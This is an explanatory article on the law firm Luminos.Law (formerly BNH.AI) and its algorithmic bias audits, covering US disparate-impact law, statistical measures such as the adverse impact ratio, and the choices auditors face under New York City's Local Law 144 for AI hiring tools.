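# Algorithmic bias audits by Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI), including audits of AI hiring tools

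## The firm and the discrimination law behind its tests

Luminos.Law, which opened in 2020 as BNH.AI, was a small law firm in Washington, D.C., run by lawyers and data scientists, that advised companies on the legal risks of artificial intelligence. Its work included bias audits, which test whether a model's outputs differ across groups that discrimination law protects, such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. Employers use such models to rank job candidates, lenders use them to approve loans, and insurers use them to set prices. In each field, a company can break the law even if nobody designed its model to discriminate. ZwillGen, a larger technology-law firm in the same city, bought Luminos.Law at the end of 2024 and now offers the testing itself.

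### A law firm that a data scientist could co-own

Andrew Burt, a lawyer, and Patrick Hall, a data scientist, founded the firm, and "bnh" is shorthand for "Burt and Hall". Burt was chief legal officer of Immuta, a data-governance company that incubated the firm. Hall was a senior director at H2O.ai, which makes open-source machine-learning software. Both kept those jobs, according to Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*. The firm officially launched on 19 March 2020, after about a month of operation, according to BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020).

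The firm sold advice on liability, covering what could go wrong with a client's model and how to reduce the risk. Burt wanted lawyers and data scientists to work together because, he argued, they barely understand each other. Interviewed for *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021), he gave examples of questions that need both, such as how to segment the people in a dataset to satisfy current fairness rules, and when to retrain a model. Any bias audit starts with the first question, which needs a lawyer to identify the groups the law protects and a statistician to judge whether the data can support a comparison between them.

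The two men could not have owned the firm together in most of the United States. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow, bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers and bars nonlawyers from owning part of a law practice. According to APRL (2024), an association of legal-ethics lawyers, the District of Columbia was the only exception for decades, until Utah opened a trial scheme and Arizona abolished the rule in 2021. The District's own Rule 5.4(b) lets a nonlawyer hold a financial interest in a firm if he or she does professional work that helps the firm serve its clients. The D.C. Bar explains that the nonlawyer must follow the lawyers' rules of conduct and must not interfere with the lawyers' independent judgment, and that the lawyer partners are responsible for the nonlawyer's ethical breaches.

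Hall could be a partner in Washington, whereas elsewhere he could have worked for the firm only as an employee or an outside expert. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who later became managing partner, still described the District as the only U.S. jurisdiction that allowed such co-equal ownership in a December 2022 interview (Murph, 2022, *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*). Arizona also allowed it by then.

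The same rule requires a co-owned firm in the District to have legal services as its sole purpose, and it bars anyone from buying into the firm purely as an investment. The D.C. Bar has proposed an amendment that would loosen "sole" to "principal" purpose. The firm took the name Luminos.Law in 2023, and in April 2024 it spun off a separate company, Luminos.AI, to sell testing tools that included a bias calculator. Burt said the products needed a dedicated development team and outside investment, which the professional rules for law firms forbid (Dino, 2024, *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm*). The new company had already raised $1.7 million.

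ZwillGen acquired the law firm itself in a deal that closed on 31 December 2024. The deal included the firm's lawyers, data scientists, technology and "proprietary processes", according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025), and ZwillGen did not disclose the price. Marc Zwillinger, ZwillGen's founder, said AI testing was "definitely a capacity we didn't have before", as Andrews reported in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*.

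Two businesses now sell what grew out of Luminos.Law. Lawyers at ZwillGen's AI Division, which Leong directs, plan and interpret audits for clients. ZwillGen advertises model audits and testing plans for the statistical analysis of a model's outcomes "for validity and bias". ZwillGen's *Brenda Leong* credits her team at Luminos.Law with many of the audit and testing processes ZwillGen uses today. LuminosAI, as the spin-off now writes its name, sells software that clients use to run the tests in-house. It is an independent company with Burt as chief executive, but a ZwillGen affiliate has invested in it. In March 2026, ZwillGen and LuminosAI launched a joint product that runs ZwillGen's governance policies on LuminosAI's platform, as ZwillGen (2026) announced.

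### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. The first, disparate treatment, covers intentional discrimination, such as a delivery company refusing to hire women as drivers because they are women.

A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, and the claimant need not prove intent to discriminate. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes such a complaint against Amazon. Strict delivery quotas do not mention sex, but a former delivery driver alleged that they effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this disproportionately affected women.

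A developer who enters each applicant's sex into a model and lets it score women lower has a disparate-treatment problem. Removing the sex column can still leave a disparate-impact problem, because other inputs, such as a gap in employment, a part-time job or membership of a women's sports team, can carry much of the same information. The developer may never notice unless someone compares the model's results group by group, as a bias audit does.

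A gap between groups does not by itself make a practice unlawful. Ogletree, an employment law firm, describes three steps in employment cases. The worker first identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

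If a résumé-screening model passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap supports the first step. Evidence that people with higher scores do the job better would help the employer with the second. Another version of the model that predicts performance equally well but has a smaller gap would help the worker with the third. An audit that measures only the gap therefore leaves most of the legal question open, and ZwillGen's offer to test for validity as well as bias addresses more of it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job-discrimination complaints, phrases the second step as a question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Her article, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), applies that question to AI.

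### The statutes, and who still enforces them

The main employment discrimination statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added them to the statute in 1991.

Federal agencies have since largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, set a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told agencies to give such claims low priority. Under an EEOC memorandum of 15 September 2025, the agency closes complaints that rest solely on disparate impact. An Amazon driver whose complaint was closed sued the EEOC that October, arguing that Title VII obliges it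 to investigate. Seyfarth thinks a single plaintiff's case is unlikely to change the agency's priorities.

The Justice Department then challenged disparate-impact theory itself. According to OPM, the federal government's personnel office, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM has removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The worry is that an employer who fears liability for a gap between racial groups will close it by choosing people by race, which is disparate treatment. The opinion also calls for a broader reading of business necessity, which would make it easier for employers to justify their tests, according to Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies*. Burrows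 counters that disparate-impact law protects qualified workers of every background from screens that create unfair barriers.

This dispute affects auditors' work because the 1978 Uniform Guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a selection ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute remains in force because, as Ogletree points out, an agency cannot repeal it, and rejected applicants can still sue employers.

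Two main statutes prohibit discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers consumer and business credit. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, so a mortgage lender must satisfy both.

The federal retreat has a greater effect under ECOA than under Title VII, because Congress spelled out the steps of a disparate-impact claim only in Title VII. Under ECOA, the theory rested largely on court interpretations and on Regulation B, the rule that implements the act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B to state that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) notes that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In practice, the bureau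 had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. Its spring report to Congress described a focus on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact enforcement in August.

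It is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit to overturn the new rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Disparate-impact claims are more secure under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows them, and a regulator cannot undo that ruling. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to drop its disparate-impact rules and leave the interpretation to judges, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains. HUD has also said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis,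 since they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

Some states are taking the opposite approach to the federal government. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, employment and housing. Smith (2026) welcomed the announcement on behalf of a fair-housing group in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to halt them. The association's lawyers call the rules the most "expansive and aggressive" in the nation (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

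The states were already the main regulators of insurance. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. Its definition of unfair discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, covers the use of data that correlate with a protected trait and lead to disproportionately negative outcomes for that group, beyond what the underlying insurance risk justifies. A state regulation in force since November 2023 requires life insurers to document how they test for such outcomes and what they do about them. Changes in federal policy therefore do not remove Colorado insurers' duty to test.

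### Why a client would have lawyers run the test

A company that tests its own model for bias creates evidence that can be used against it. Suppose its engineers find that the model approves Black applicants at three-quarters the rate of white applicants, and say so in an email. In a later lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand that email during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and argue that the company knew about the disparity.

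Attorney-client privilege is the main way around this. It lets a client keep communications with its lawyer confidential when their purpose is legal advice. If a law firm designs the test, runs it and reports the result as part of its advice on liability, the client has a good argument that the report stays private, even if the results are unfavourable. Courts have long extended the privilege to experts who help a lawyer advise, starting with an accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), so an ordinary law firm could hire a statistician. At BNH.AI, the statistician already worked inside the firm, under the rules that bind lawyers.

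Attorney-client privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A plaintiff who cannot get the lawyers' memorandum may still get the model's scores and have another expert repeat the calculations. Copying a lawyer on a routine quality check does not make it legal advice, and a client who shares the report with outsiders may lose the privilege.

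LuminosAI, the software company, states this selling point more plainly than the law firm does. On its *Data & Model Testing Tools* page, it offers to "strengthen attorney-client privilege" by moving sensitive tests onto a platform with access logs and privilege warnings. According to its entry on Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, documenting an AI system takes input from many teams, which puts the privilege at risk and makes it harder to assess problems honestly. This is a vendor's pitch, and no platform can create a privilege that the purpose of the test does not support. But the reasoning about incentives is sound, because people look harder for problems when finding them will not count against them. The secrecy disadvantages applicants, who cannot learn that a private audit took place or whether the audited company fixed what it found.

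By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Employers cannot use privilege to keep those figures secret. But an employer could commission a confidential test and adjust the tool before ordering the required audit.

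## How the firm measured bias in a model

The firm said it started with the measures that courts and regulators already used in discrimination cases, then added newer ones from academic research. While promoting the Luminos.AI software, Burt told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that testing against legal thresholds was "the floor," the minimum a company should do.

Hall had already argued for the same order in lending. Fairness researchers often compare a model's error rates between groups, whereas courts and regulators have generally compared how often each group receives a favourable outcome, such as a loan approval. In *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021), Hall, Cox and colleagues warned that a lender who chooses a model by error rates alone may widen the gap in approvals. They thought the traditional measures might be "the safer route".

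In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, published Special Publication 1270, a guide to bias in AI that the firm's founders, Burt and Hall, helped write. According to its section on the law, courts and regulators had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias, and the standards were still evolving.

### Microwave and the Bias Calculator

Coyer's *Boutique Firm BNH.AI Launches AI Bias Calculator Ahead of New NYC Law* reported that the firm had turned part of this work into Microwave, a free software tool and its first for the public. Organisations could use it to test a model's results by race, ethnicity, sex and other demographic labels. Any such calculator needs the model's output and a group label for each person, which it uses to compare the groups.

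The firm also developed the Bias Calculator, which passed to Luminos.AI. According to Luminos' product page, *Bias Calculator*, the tool gives users colour-coded tables, plain-English explanations and advice on reducing any bias. "Clear thresholds" mark the results that could create liability. Clients can also plug in their own code or somebody else's, so they can include the additional research metrics that Burt wanted.

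The company advertises tests for "practical and statistical significance" in *Data & Model Testing Tools* but names no formula. In this field, practical significance means a gap is large enough to matter, and statistical significance means chance alone would rarely produce it. The formulas below are the usual ways to measure the two, but their use in the Bias Calculator is an inference.

Colour-coded thresholds are convenient for a lawyer who does not read statistics, but they can suggest more certainty than the law provides. SolasAI, a rival vendor, tells users to ask their compliance department or lawyers which thresholds to apply, and its software then checks the results against those thresholds. By 2026 LuminosAI was scoring the severity of findings automatically, approving low-risk systems and sending others to human reviewers. Its example of a system that needs full legal review is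 an AI hiring tool.

### How large is the gap?

Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 225 of 500 Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 45%. The adverse impact ratio, or AIR, divides one by the other:

AIR = protected group's approval rate ÷ comparison group's approval rate = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

This model fails the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies used to decide which employers to look at more closely. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to prove to the agencies that the test was valid. Proving validity was technically difficult and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

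According to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb in 1988, and federal appeals courts have also refused to treat it as decisive. A ratio below 0.8 can be enough for the first step of a disparate-impact case, but not always, especially with few applicants, and a ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer. Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023) notes that financial regulators had set no threshold for lenders. Some practitioners look more closely at ratios below 0.8 and others at ratios below 0.9.

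The AIR also depends on how selective a process is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap affects a far larger share of Black applicants.

Subtracting the rates reverses the order, with a gap of half a percentage point at the first employer and 17 points at the second. Hall and colleagues list this difference, which analysts call the marginal effect, among the established measures for lending. It is 15 points in the loan example. An auditor who reports both figures makes it harder for a client to pick the more flattering one.

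### Could chance explain it?

Even a fair process produces some gaps by luck. The usual check for two approval rates is a two-proportion test, which divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall approval rate. In the loan example, p is 825 ÷ 1,500, or 0.55. The denominator is about 0.027, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.027, or about 5.5. If the model approved both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in ten million samples. Analysts commonly treat a z of about 2 or more as significant, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm.

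If a small lender approves 24 of 40 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the rates are still 60% and 45% and the AIR is still 0.75, but z falls to about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Approving one more Black applicant would raise the AIR to 0.83 and satisfy the four-fifths rule. For samples this small, analysts often prefer Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on an approximation.

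Sixty applicants are too few to tell whether the small lender's model is fair, so a low z does not show that it is. In a very large sample, even a tiny difference can give a high z. With a million applicants in each group, approval rates of 60% and 59.8% give a z of about 2.9, although the AIR is 0.997 and few people would think the gap important.

It therefore makes sense to test both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, as the Bias Calculator is meant to do. According to NIST's 2022 guide, some federal appeals courts have rejected the requirement that plaintiffs also show practical significance, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter, while others still find it useful. A client with a tiny but statistically significant gap may therefore face less legal risk in some parts of the country than in others.

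### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Many models produce a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff later. The standardized mean difference, or SMD, compares the scores themselves:

SMD = (group A's average score − group B's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose white applicants have an average credit score of 700 and Black applicants 670, with a standard deviation of 60 in each group. The SMD is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, which statisticians conventionally call a medium difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Black applicant scores higher than about 31% of white applicants. A t-test, the z calculation's equivalent for averages, shows whether chance could explain the difference.

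The same scores can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the cutoff:

| Minimum score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 700 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 760 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

A lender could pass the AIR test by setting the cutoff at 640, without changing how it ranks applicants. Raghavan and Kim warn about this problem in hiring, where a recruiter may keep using the ranking after the first screen. An employer may also have no fixed cutoff and interview people in order of score until it finds someone to hire. The SMD does not depend on a cutoff, so it is useful alongside the AIR.

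### Lending: approvals and the search for a better model

The founders' writing on methods is most detailed for lending. A lender first compares approvals and scores as described above. A gap may reflect differences in income or debt, so analysts often then run a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much of the gap remains among applicants with similar finances. *AI Bias Testing for Fair Lending* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio among the factors to include. Analysts have to choose these factors carefully, because controlling for one that is a stand-in for race can hide a real problem.

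If a gap remains, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the business about as well with a smaller gap. Computer scientists have invented many methods for building one, which adjust the training data, add a fairness penalty during training, or change the model's decisions afterwards. Hall and colleagues thought many of these were unsuitable for American lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids a lender to use race or sex in a credit decision, arguably even to make the decision fairer.

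They preferred a search that keeps race out of every model. The developer builds many versions with different inputs and settings, measures the accuracy and disparity of each, and picks the one with the best combination of the two. In their demonstration, an automated search of this kind found several lending models that performed as well as the original with less disparate impact. Developers can also estimate how much each input contributes to accuracy and disparity, then drop inputs that add little accuracy but a lot of disparity.

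The search for less discriminatory alternatives matters legally because outsiders can rarely do it. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, point out that plaintiffs often lose unless they can show that the defendant passed over such an alternative. But plaintiffs usually have neither the training data nor the means to rebuild the model. Black et al. (2024) examine a duty on companies to do the search themselves, using the outside monitoring of Upstart, an online lender, as a case study. They start from the fact that developers can often build several equally accurate models that affect groups differently.

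Even if no model uses data on race, someone still has to use it to compare the candidate models. The Justice Department's recent objections to race-conscious decisions may therefore lead to disputes about this comparison too. A developer who picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models applies one set of rules to all applicants, which looks easier to defend than changing individual decisions based on race.

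Hall's 2021 advice also assumed that federal regulators cared about outcomes. Two of the main bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, dropped disparate impact from their fair-lending examinations in July and August 2025, according to *Disparate Impact Testing Techniques* (2026). LuminosAI still links its disparate-impact tests to the EEOC and the CFPB, and calls its statistical tests "regulator-approved". That phrase now describes federal regulators' past practice better than their current policy. Private plaintiffs and state officials remain more likely to be interested in the results.

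### Insurance: prices and inferred race

The founders wrote less about insurance, so this description relies on general practice. Insurers often charge people different prices instead of accepting or refusing them, so an approval ratio may reveal little. Suppose white customers pay $1,000 a year on average and Black customers pay $1,100, with a standard deviation of $400. The SMD is 0.25. The next step under Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination is to check whether the price difference goes beyond the underlying risk.

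If the insurer pays out $700 a year on the average white customer and $770 on the average Black customer, and both groups get back 70 cents per dollar of premium, Black customers' higher premiums match the higher cost of covering them. If it pays out only $715 on the average Black customer at the same premiums, that group gets back 65 cents per dollar, and the insurer needs to explain the difference.

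This calculation requires knowing who is Black, and many companies do not. Lenders have the same problem because they generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages. A common solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. Ignoring other groups, someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has a 75% chance of being Black. The analyst can then give that person a weight of 0.75 in the Black average and 0.25 in the white average.

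The CFPB and the Justice Department have both used BISG in enforcement actions, according to *AI Bias Testing for Fair Lending*. LuminosAI sells a "demographic inference engine" for the same purpose as BISG, and Legaltech Hub lists it separately from the Bias Calculator. The engine may well use BISG, but the company does not name its method.

Inferred race is good enough for estimating averages but is poor evidence about any individual. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which can hide a real gap. They can also exaggerate a gap, because BISG identifies Black people most confidently in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where people may have lower incomes than Black people elsewhere. An auditor should therefore report how much the result changes under other assumptions, especially when it is close to a threshold.

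### Hiring: who gets through

In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually selection for the next stage. In *Why You Need to Care About AI Bias in 2026* (2026), the employment law firm Fisher Phillips uses the same rates as the loan example, with 60% of men and 45% of women passing an assessment. It treats the resulting ratio of 0.75 as a warning that calls for a closer look.

*Measuring Personality through Images*, a 2022 study of a hiring test that scores personality from people's choices between pictures, reported a group difference only when it met at least two of three criteria: an AIR below 0.8, a medium or large difference in scores, and a gap of more than two standard deviations. One such difference was in agreeableness, where men and Asian and Hispanic respondents were at a disadvantage. The researchers found similar gaps on the written questionnaire that the picture test was meant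 to reproduce, so the pictures were probably not the cause.

Group comparisons are weakest for disability. A candidate with a tremor may fail a timed game unrelated to the job, even if disabled candidates as a group do as well as everyone else. As NIST pointed out, removing gaps between groups will not necessarily prevent this, and the employer may still have to offer that person another way to take the test.

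### What a good ratio can hide

An analyst can calculate the AIR without finding out whether a model's assessments are correct. A lender that approved a random 60% of every group would have an expected AIR of 1, even though its choices would not predict who repays. Raghavan and Kim make the same criticism of every test that only compares selection rates. The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms covered disparities in selection but not whether a tool measures important job-related traits.

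A model can also approve two groups at the same rate but wrongly reject more people from one of them. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans, and 70 in each group would repay. The model approves 60 from each group, so the AIR is 1. But it approves 58 of the 70 white applicants who would repay and only 45 of the 70 Black applicants who would. It has wrongly rejected 17% of creditworthy white applicants and 36% of creditworthy Black applicants.

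A model can have equal error rates across groups and still approve them at different rates. Suppose 70% of white applicants but only 50% of Black applicants would repay, perhaps because of differences in family wealth. A model that predicted every applicant's outcome correctly would have an AIR of 0.71. Hall, who had by then co-founded the firm, made this point with Curtis and Pandey in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023): "A perfectly accurate model can cause bias harms." To equalise approvals, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or accept some who would not. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation, concludes that no predictive algorithm can equalise selection rates, false positives and accuracy all at once, which means someone has to decide which gap matters most.

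Developers can also adjust a model to reach a pass mark. Raghavan and Kim describe hiring vendors who test a model, remove the inputs that cause a disparity, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. The vendors may want a fairer model, but the same routine lets a company reduce its legal risk without learning why the disparity arose. Any tool with fixed thresholds, including the Bias Calculator, encourages this. Raghavan and Kim also consider selection-rate tests ill-suited to software that writes text about candidates, because there is no single yes-or-no decision to count. LuminosAI says its calculator works on generative models too, but these need a different kind of test before anyone can calculate a ratio.

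There is still a good case for starting with the legal measures, which use approvals and scores. These exist for every applicant, and an opposing expert can recalculate them. Real error rates often can't be known, because a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid and an employer never sees the work of candidates it did not hire. Past outcomes can also be misleading, for instance when the "good employees" in the training data are those a biased manager rated highly.

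These figures are also the ones most likely to appear in a complaint against a law firm's client. Raghavan and Kim accept selection-rate tests as one part of a wider set of checks, which is close to what Burt recommended. Burt did not tell IAPP which research metrics to add to the legal minimum, and a client that measured only that minimum would learn more about its risk of being sued than about whether its model was fair.

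## Auditing a hiring tool under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City prescribes which measures of bias to calculate in the yearly audits that Local Law 144 requires. BNH.AI carried out some of the first of these. In a 2023 article for IAPP, written shortly before enforcement began that July, the firm described choices that the rules left to the auditor, some of which can change the result.

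Later research shows how common these problems became. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 Local Law 144 audits the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Eleven auditors produced them, so the findings describe the industry as a whole, not BNH.AI's work specifically. The audits came from 44 published reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. A few reports containing many audits can therefore have a large effect on the percentages.

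### Is the tool covered?

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening even if a person makes the final choice. It does not cover searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied for the job.

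New York City's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, explains that "substantially" means the tool is the only factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules a human decision. If recruiters pick ten people to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit", the employer needs an audit. An employer who treats the score as one minor factor does not need one. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at the firm, told Fleischer-Black for *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) that many companies took the position that their tools fell outside the law for this reason.

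The boundaries of the tool can also be unclear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the AEDT alone, the whole decision process around it, or part of that process. Hiring software often combines several vendors' programs. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a résumé reader that shows no bias by itself but contributes to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cutoff. An auditor who tested only the résumé reader would miss that discrimination.

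### Who may do the audit

DCWP does not license or approve auditors. It disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, or who has a significant financial interest in either company. A vendor may commission an independent audit of its tool and share the audit with customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

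BNH.AI also advised companies on reducing bias in their models, which could conflict with these rules. A firm that had helped a vendor change a tool might count as having helped develop it, which would bar the firm from auditing it. DCWP's guide does not address this case, and the IAPP article does not explain how BNH.AI kept its advising separate from its auditing.

### Whose data?

The auditor normally needs historical data, meaning records of people whom employers have already assessed with the tool. Each record must include the tool's output and the person's sex and race or ethnicity. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

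BNH.AI pointed out that the rules set no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute to the pool. An employer that supplied 50 of 100,000 records could apparently rely on the result, even if its applicants had little in common with the rest. The employers in the pool also don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling different jobs can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a tool screens applicants for a warehouse and a finance company:

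| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The finance company could publish the bottom row, although its tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in real data from 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The averages across positions looked balanced, according to Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool's selections failed the four-fifths rule for their group. The study covers only one vendor, but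 it shows that BNH.AI had good reason to worry about pooled data.

Readers of a published audit often cannot tell whether pooling is a problem. Gerchick and colleagues could rarely work out how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. They found identical figures in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all covered tools from the vendor HireVue, and thought the reports probably drew on the same analyses.

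Getting the data may depend on the vendor, which often stores the tool's outputs but has no duty under the law to help. BNH.AI warned that vendors might refuse because they feared liability, had a conflict of interest or did not want to spend the time. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that a vendor can decline by citing trade secrets. A willing vendor may still have only the scores, because only the employer holds the applicants' race and sex. BNH.AI had seen cases where several organisations had to contribute before it could build a usable dataset.

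DCWP forbids auditors from inferring missing race or sex data, so they cannot use BISG or software like LuminosAI's demographic inference engine for these audits.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and BNH.AI noted that the rules define test data only as data that is not historical. The published summary must explain where the test data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports. Some of the audits generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function rather than the tool, so their results reveal nothing about the tool.

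The auditor must also choose the period and region the data will cover. BNH.AI thought one, two or three years of data could be reasonable, and that an audit of New York jobs might need to include applicants from nearby states. DCWP leaves these choices open but expects the summary to explain any limits on the data.

The firm also had to consider how to count repeat applicants. The same person may apply for dozens of jobs at one company, and the tool may assess each application differently. Suppose 50 women each apply once and the tool selects 25 of them, the same rate as for men. One of the women then applies for 20 more jobs and the tool rejects her every time. If the auditor counts applications instead of people, the women's selection rate falls from 50% to 36%, and its ratio to the men's rate falls from 1.0 to 0.71. Removing the extra applications would avoid this, but BNH.AI worried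 that removing them could look like cherry-picking.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects people for the next stage, the auditor makes two calculations:

selection rate = applicants selected ÷ applicants assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The impact ratio is the city's version of the AIR, and it always uses the most-selected group as the comparison. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives an example in which a résumé tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. The auditor then calculates the ratio for seven racial and ethnic groups. Black applicants have the lowest, at 0.84.

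Next, the auditor repeats the calculation for every combination of sex and race, which can reveal disadvantages that don't show up in the separate categories. BNH.AI described this as a step beyond the EEOC's own practice. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41%, compared with 52% of white men. The ratio is 0.79, lower than for women as a whole or for Native Americans as a whole.

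They also make the groups very small. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. The Hartford, an insurer, published an audit of two jobs with about 140 applications each. It warned that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless", as Fleischer-Black reported.

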